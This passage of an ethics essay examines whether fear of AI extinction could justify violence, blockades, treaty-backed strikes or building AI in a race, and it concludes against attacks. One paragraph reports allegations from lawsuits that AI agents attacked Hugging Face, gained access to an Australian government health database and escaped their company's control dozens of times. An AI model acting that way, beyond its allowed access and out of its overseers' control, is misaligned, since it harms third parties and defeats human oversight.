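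Primoratz would refuse the exception even on Hubinger's estimate, because he requires very strong reasons, and nobody can have them if the disaster would probably not have happened anyway. A last-window theorist who demands good evidence as well as a deadline should also refuse it for now. Anyone who follows the International Court of Justice should refuse it too, since the harm is far from certain.

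Threshold deontologists differ in how they treat risk. If expected deaths count in full, even LeCun's upper limit of 0.01% amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, so the danger is large enough on almost anyone's estimate. If the probability of catastrophe must be at least 1%, the 2023 researchers' median of 5% is high enough. If it must be at least 10%, Hubinger's estimate is high enough but the researchers' median is not. If an act must reduce the risk by some minimum amount, the test cannot be applied until someone proposes an act.

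Orend's excuse depends on terror, which fits badly with a danger whose probability people have been estimating for years, though it might apply to someone who had just read Coxon's post and panicked. A consequentialist uses probability and closeness to work out what an act would achieve, not as separate tests, and can think the danger almost certain and still keep the ordinary rules. Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom above 95%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, but he also argues that people should not trust themselves to decide when murder is necessary.

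## Acts committed or proposed to prevent an AI catastrophe

A forecast of disaster does not by itself permit anyone to break a moral constraint. It also matters whether the proposed act would lower the risk, whether a permissible act would work as well, and whether the person who would act has the right to make that decision. In April 2026 a man allegedly tried to kill an AI executive. Others have proposed that governments use military force to enforce an AI treaty, and some companies build systems they consider dangerous partly because they expect others to build them anyway.

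### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The firebomb thrown at Altman's house before dawn on April 10 set fire to a gate and injured nobody. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that he was carrying a document about "our impending extinction", in which he allegedly wrote that he had to lead by example if he was going to urge others to kill.

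Moreno-Gama faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, and two federal charges. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5 (Newsday, 2026). A judge then kept him in jail to protect the public, while accepting that he might be seriously mentally ill (Courthouse News, *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*). At a hearing in July, his lawyer blamed acute psychosis, and the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19 (Rodríguez, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). If psychosis explains the attack, it may excuse him, but that excuse, like the one Orend describes, would not extend to anyone else.

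Groups that campaign against advanced AI condemned the attack, including the Future of Life Institute; Pause AI, which wants to halt the most advanced systems by legal means; and Stop AI, which also blockades company offices. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that both groups said Moreno-Gama had never been a member. He had posted 34 messages on Pause AI's public forum, and the group said none of them explicitly called for violence. On Stop AI's forum, he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and he stopped posting when someone told him it would.

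In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to shelter in place after callers told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, had threatened to murder people there. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another leader of the group during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence, and he then disappeared. David Krueger, an AI researcher who campaigns against AI companies, phoned their security teams to warn them.

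Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, replied that it is easy to confuse people who want to regulate or pause a technology with those who want to destroy it by force. Both can be right. A true warning can still move an unstable person to violence. That risk is a reason to word the warning carefully and to report threats, as Krueger did, but a poor reason to withhold it, because other people need it to decide what governments should do.

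### Whether belief in extinction has a limit

According to Krueger, other critics have told AI campaigners for years that anyone who really thought AI could kill everyone would be bombing AI companies. If that is true, either the campaigners are insincere or their belief is itself dangerous.

In the essay he published after the attack, Yudkowsky answers that a belief is not false merely because someone could use it to argue for violence. This is correct, but part of the criticism still holds. If thresholds count expected lives, belief in a possible extinction does remove almost every limit on what a person may do. This is a fault in that way of applying a threshold, and it doesn't affect absolutism or views that require a good chance of success.

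Even on the expected-loss reading, the act has to lower the risk. Yudkowsky compares an attack to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which doesn't work whether the parent is 10% or 99.9% sure of the diagnosis. One commenter thought this was unfair to the attacker's reasoning, since an AI executive does contribute to the danger, and suggested comparing the attack to killing cigarette smokers, though that would not cure the child either.

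History also counts against the idea that sincere believers turn to violence. Yudkowsky points out that many people in the 1940s expected nuclear weapons to spread until someone used them, but they worked on international controls rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines. Krueger mentions a contrary precedent, the bombing of abortion clinics by people who thought they were preventing murders. Still, most people who consider abortion murder have never attacked a clinic, so the belief does not compel violence.

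### Why an attack would not stop AI

Yudkowsky's main argument is about how the AI industry works. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI built in any country could kill people in every country, so a ban has to be effective everywhere.
2. Companies can replace anyone. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it, Google would appoint someone else, and if Google gave up AI, its researchers would go to other companies.
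3. The scarce resource is specialised chips. Nvidia sells all it can make, so if one company closed, its competitors would buy the chips it no longer needed.
4. Removing one person or company would therefore cause a slight delay, after which the same thing would happen.

He contrasts this with campaigns where partial success is worth something. Someone who stops one coal-fired power station keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air. But stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, because on his view everyone would still die, only a little later.

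A delay could be valuable if someone used the time, but the people most likely to use it are those trying to persuade governments to act, and an attack makes their work harder. Krueger expects terrorism to discredit the movement, give governments an excuse to suppress dissent, and turn AI into a matter of national security, with less public oversight and international cooperation. Suppose governments have a 20% chance of agreeing on an effective ban in time, and a week's delay would raise this to 20.1%. If the attack also lost the campaign enough support to lower the chance by one percentage point, the chance would end up at 19.1%, leaving humanity in more danger than before.

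These figures are invented, but they show what someone would have to know before claiming that an attack would help. Besides showing that the target is contributing to the danger, the attacker would need good evidence about how quickly the company would recover and how governments and the public would respond.

Another commenter suggested that violence, like a hunger strike, might signal how seriously someone takes the danger. Moreno-Gama gave a similar reason, if he wrote the document police found on him. But hunger strikers risk only their own lives, and the public can easily see an attack as madness. Even a hunger strike is a weak signal. Guido Reichstadter, another founder of Stop AI, went without food for 30 days outside Anthropic's headquarters in 2025 to demand a meeting with Amodei, and received no answer.

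### The evidence on nonviolence

Yudkowsky adds that nonviolent movements succeed more often, at least in states with functioning police. The best-known evidence is Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which members of Stop AI used to cite. Chenoweth and Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones and 26% of the violent ones succeeded.

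The comparison has several weaknesses. The campaigns aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence, whereas AI campaigners want a change of policy. Krueger admits that it is unclear how to apply the findings, though he expects nonviolence to matter even more for a narrower aim. People may also turn to violence where peaceful protest has little hope, in which case violent campaigns would fail more often even if violence itself did not reduce their chances. And the study compares mass movements, so none of its cases closely resembles an attack by one man with a firebomb.

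Experiments avoid some of these problems. Orazani and colleagues (2021) combined the results of studies in which people read news articles about violent or nonviolent protests, some real and some invented, and then rated the protesters' cause. Reading about nonviolent protest increased support modestly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The estimated effect of reading about violent protest was −0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.12), so it is unclear whether it changed support at all. A critic of this work objects that real violence can also intimidate people, which reading a news article in a laboratory does not, and that researchers may be reluctant to publish results favourable to violence.

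The experiments provide stronger evidence that violence wins no sympathy than that it backfires badly. The first point is enough for the moral question, because a person who wants to break a moral constraint needs strong evidence that doing so will help, and nobody has shown that an attack on an AI company would.

### If it did work

Some of Yudkowsky's readers were uneasy that he spent so long on whether violence works. If people should refrain from violence because it is futile, someone who thinks of a better plan seems free to carry it out. Yudkowsky denied having said that terrorism would be worthwhile if it worked, and referred people to his 2008 essay on why humans should not trust their own conclusions that murder is necessary. He stresses futility because he thinks that argument answers everyone, including people who would not be moved by hearing that the campaigners have morals.

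Attempted murder is wrong because killing people is wrong, not because the attempt would be futile. Anyone who claims an exception has to show, among other things, that the killing would avert the disaster and that nothing else would. The fact that an attack would not work defeats that claim, so the ordinary prohibition stands. An absolutist would add that the killing would be wrong even if it worked. Only a consequentialist could hold that an attack is wrong solely because of its effects, and those would include the effects of letting people act on the judgement that a killing would avert disaster.

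Even if an AI executive is not innocent in Anscombe's sense of "not harming", attacking one differs from using force to stop a gunman, which most people think permissible. Krueger, who urges people to protest without violence, has said that the companies "have put a gun to all of our heads". But shooting a gunman removes the danger, while another executive would take Altman's place. A gunman may also be about to fire before the police can arrive, whereas legislatures and courts have time to consider what AI companies are doing, which the law currently permits. In any case, the attack also endangered Altman's husband and small child and the guards at OpenAI's offices, none of whom were threatening anybody.

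Even if the danger is real, a private attacker's lack of authority counts against the attack. Very many people have now read that AI may kill everyone, so a tiny proportion with bad judgement would be enough to produce an attack, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Moreno-Gama had no colleagues to challenge his reasoning, and the organisations he approached had rejected violence.

### Necessity in court

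Blockading an office is a much milder way of breaking the law, and members of Stop AI have claimed that the danger from AI justifies it. In autumn 2024, Kirchner and Reichstadter blocked entrances to OpenAI and a road outside it. Before a trial date in January 2025, Stop AI announced that the two would use the necessity defence, under which a court excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm.

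The first member to stand trial in San Francisco was Wynd Kaufmyn, who had helped block OpenAI's entrance on February 22, 2025. She said her lawyer would argue necessity, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). The defence also subpoenaed Altman to testify, but the court cancelled the subpoena.

California's standard instructions to jurors list what a defendant who pleads necessity has to prove. The conditions resemble those that philosophers attach to emergencies.

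| What the defendant must prove | How the blockade compares |
|---|---|
| They acted in an emergency to prevent a significant harm | Kaufmyn feared extinction, but most forecasts put the danger years away |
| They had no adequate legal alternative | Police said the protest could continue on the public pavement a few feet away |
| The act created no greater danger than the one it avoided | The protesters obstructed a business, a small harm beside extinction |
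| They believed the act was necessary | Her willingness to go to jail suggests she was sincere |
| A reasonable person would also have believed it | Blocking one door could not stop AI development by itself |
| They did not substantially contribute to the emergency | Protesters did not build the AI |

The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts in June 2026, so if the judge allowed the defence, it failed. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* describes the offer of the pavement as a place to protest, which makes it hard to argue that trespassing was the only way to do so. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that she was sentenced to 14 days and would serve seven. Her lawyer said the judge had dismissed one count, for interfering with a business, because the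 First Amendment protects speech.

KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* reported that Kaufmyn spoke of a credible risk of extinction within one to three years at a press conference before the trial. Even if she was right, the closeness of the danger would not have met the requirement of necessity, because it makes an act urgent but does not make it effective.

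But the legal defence may be the wrong test of what Kaufmyn did. A blockade is meant to persuade people, so its defenders need not show that it would stop AI immediately. It also kills nobody, so it does not need the kind of exception that would justify killing. Kaufmyn acted in public, stayed to face arrest and said she would accept the punishment. One can believe those grounds justify a sit-in and still agree that the jury applied the law correctly. Pause AI takes a stricter view. Holly Elmore, who leads its American branch, says she expelled Stop AI's founders because they wanted to break the law.

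### Lawful means still in use

The last-resort condition requires that no permissible means has a reasonable chance of averting the harm, and people are still trying several such means. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, as Reason reported in November. The bill has not become law.

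On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a court to freeze the development of the most advanced AI (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). They are suing under California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices in general. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) begins with the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI did not discover until days later. It also describes other incidents, including one in which an agent gained access to an Australian government health database. California has also sued OpenAI, alleging that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times (YAC News, 2026, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*).

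Lawsuits of this kind avoid part of the difficulty with forecasts, because a judge only has to decide whether companies broke the law in ways that have already harmed somebody, not whether AI will kill everyone. That also limits what a court is likely to order. If a court found that a company was careless with its agents, it might require stricter controls without halting development, and a Californian court cannot bind a laboratory in China.

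If lawful efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe failed, an attack on one executive would still be useless, because the chips, the researchers and the rival companies would all still exist. Someone who expects the last chance to pass within two years may think the lawful efforts are too slow, and might be right, since a bill can die in committee and a lawsuit can take years.

### A treaty backed by force

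Yudkowsky supports force if governments use it to uphold a law. He wants an international treaty that would confine the chips needed for the largest AI systems to a limited number of internationally supervised data centres. If a country built an unsupervised data centre and ignored diplomatic warnings, he thinks other countries should be willing to destroy it with conventional weapons, even if the country were North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. He first made this proposal in *Time* in 2023. It concerned states enforcing an agreement, though critics have accused him of calling for people to bomb data centres.

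He argues that states differ because lawful force can be predictable and avoidable. People who know the tax laws can pay their taxes and expect that nobody will attack them. They can learn the rules of even an unjust law, but not those of every angry stranger. A treaty could give AI developers the same assurance. On this view, Altman should have nothing to fear except ordinary enforcement of a law that applies to everyone.

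One critic of the essay replies that states can also be capricious, and that the two distinctions did not coincide in the English Civil War, when Parliament fought a king who was breaking the country's own rules. This is a fair objection to any claim that being a state is enough to justify force. The case for force under a treaty is that many governments have agreed to a public rule and apply it to themselves, and that the target has had a warning and a chance to comply. An air strike by one country acting on its own forecast would have little of this support and would look more like the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

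Under a public rule, inspectors also need to establish only whether a foreign laboratory has more chips than the treaty allows, whereas a government without such a rule must decide how likely the laboratory is to destroy humanity, and forecasts of that differ by a factor of thousands. The inspectors can still be deceived or mistaken, but they are judging a present fact, and other governments can check their work.

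Such a strike might not need a supreme emergency exception. If a data centre is a legitimate target, an air force may attack it on the same terms as a munitions factory. It is harder to justify using force in the first place. Walzer allows a country to strike first only if, among other conditions, its opponent clearly intends to injure it, and a government that builds an AI to enrich itself may intend no injury. A country that had signed the treaty would have accepted its rules, but one that had not could say that it had broken no promise. The United Nations Security Council could authorise action against such a country, unless a permanent member vetoed it.

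The strike would also have to reduce the danger overall. Suppose an attack on a nuclear-armed state has a 5% chance of provoking retaliation that kills 20 million people, an expected loss of one million. If the data centre carried a 1% risk of extinction, destroying it would save 80 million people on average. If the risk was 0.01%, it would save only 800,000 on average, fewer than the retaliation would be expected to kill. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons, because its leaders know that doing so would be disastrous for them. But he also believes that a superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone, and a government that puts the risk much lower has less reason to risk retaliation.

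He rejects the claim that a ban would require a worldwide tyranny, citing the controls that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Many people in the 1940s and 1950s thought such controls were impossible too. Readers of his essay pointed out that governments built the nuclear controls after seeing the danger at Hiroshima and in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that nuclear weapons never promised the commercial profits that AI does. Both differences make a treaty harder to reach, though the second applies less to an agreement limited to the few companies that can afford the largest systems.

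### Building it because others will

AI companies have their own emergency argument. A company may believe that its product could be catastrophic and still build it, because it expects others to build it anyway and they may be less careful. Anthropic, for example, argues in *Claude's Constitution* that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier.

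Bernard Williams described a famous version of this choice in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work and opposes chemical weapons, can take a job developing them. If he refuses, someone else will take the job and pursue the research more eagerly. Williams thought a utilitarian would have to tell George to accept, and would overlook the importance of George himself doing what he believed was wrong.

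The company's argument relies on the same fact that makes an attack on Altman futile, which is that someone else would take over the work. Yudkowsky accepts this in both cases. He says AI researchers are right that others would take their places if they resigned, whether or not that excuses them. Futility removes any case for an attack, but it doesn't give researchers permission to take part in something harmful, just as a looter isn't excused because other looters would have emptied the shop.

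A company that expects to lower the risk has a better argument for joining the race than one that only expects another company to take its place if it stays out. Suppose a careless company working alone would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a careful rival with a 10% chance joins the race and is equally likely to finish first, the average risk falls to 15%. But competition may make both companies hurry. If hurrying raises each company's risk by a third, to about 13% and 27%, the average returns to 20%. Whether the careful company should join therefore depends on how much it speeds up the others. This is hard to measure, and the company has a financial reason to underestimate it.

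The argument also faces Walzer's objection to the bombing of Hiroshima, that people cannot plead an emergency they could end by changing their own policy. If each company builds because the rest are building, together they are creating the danger that each one cites. A single company can fairly reply that Truman could have changed his demand for unconditional surrender by himself, while no AI company can stop the others by stopping. But the company can still avoid provoking its competitors, offer to stop if they do, and support a binding limit on all of them. Axios has reported that leaders of several AI companies have asked governments to slow the race, which is at least the kind of request they must make if they rely on this argument.

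No electorate has authorised these companies to risk everyone's life. Their work is legal because legislatures have not forbidden it, which is weaker than permission from the people in danger. A company that acts only because others will should therefore state in advance what would make it stop, such as a verified agreement among its rivals, and accept outside inspection to prove that it has stopped. If it opposed every enforceable limit while saying that it builds only because nobody else will stop, it would be helping to preserve the situation it uses to justify its work.
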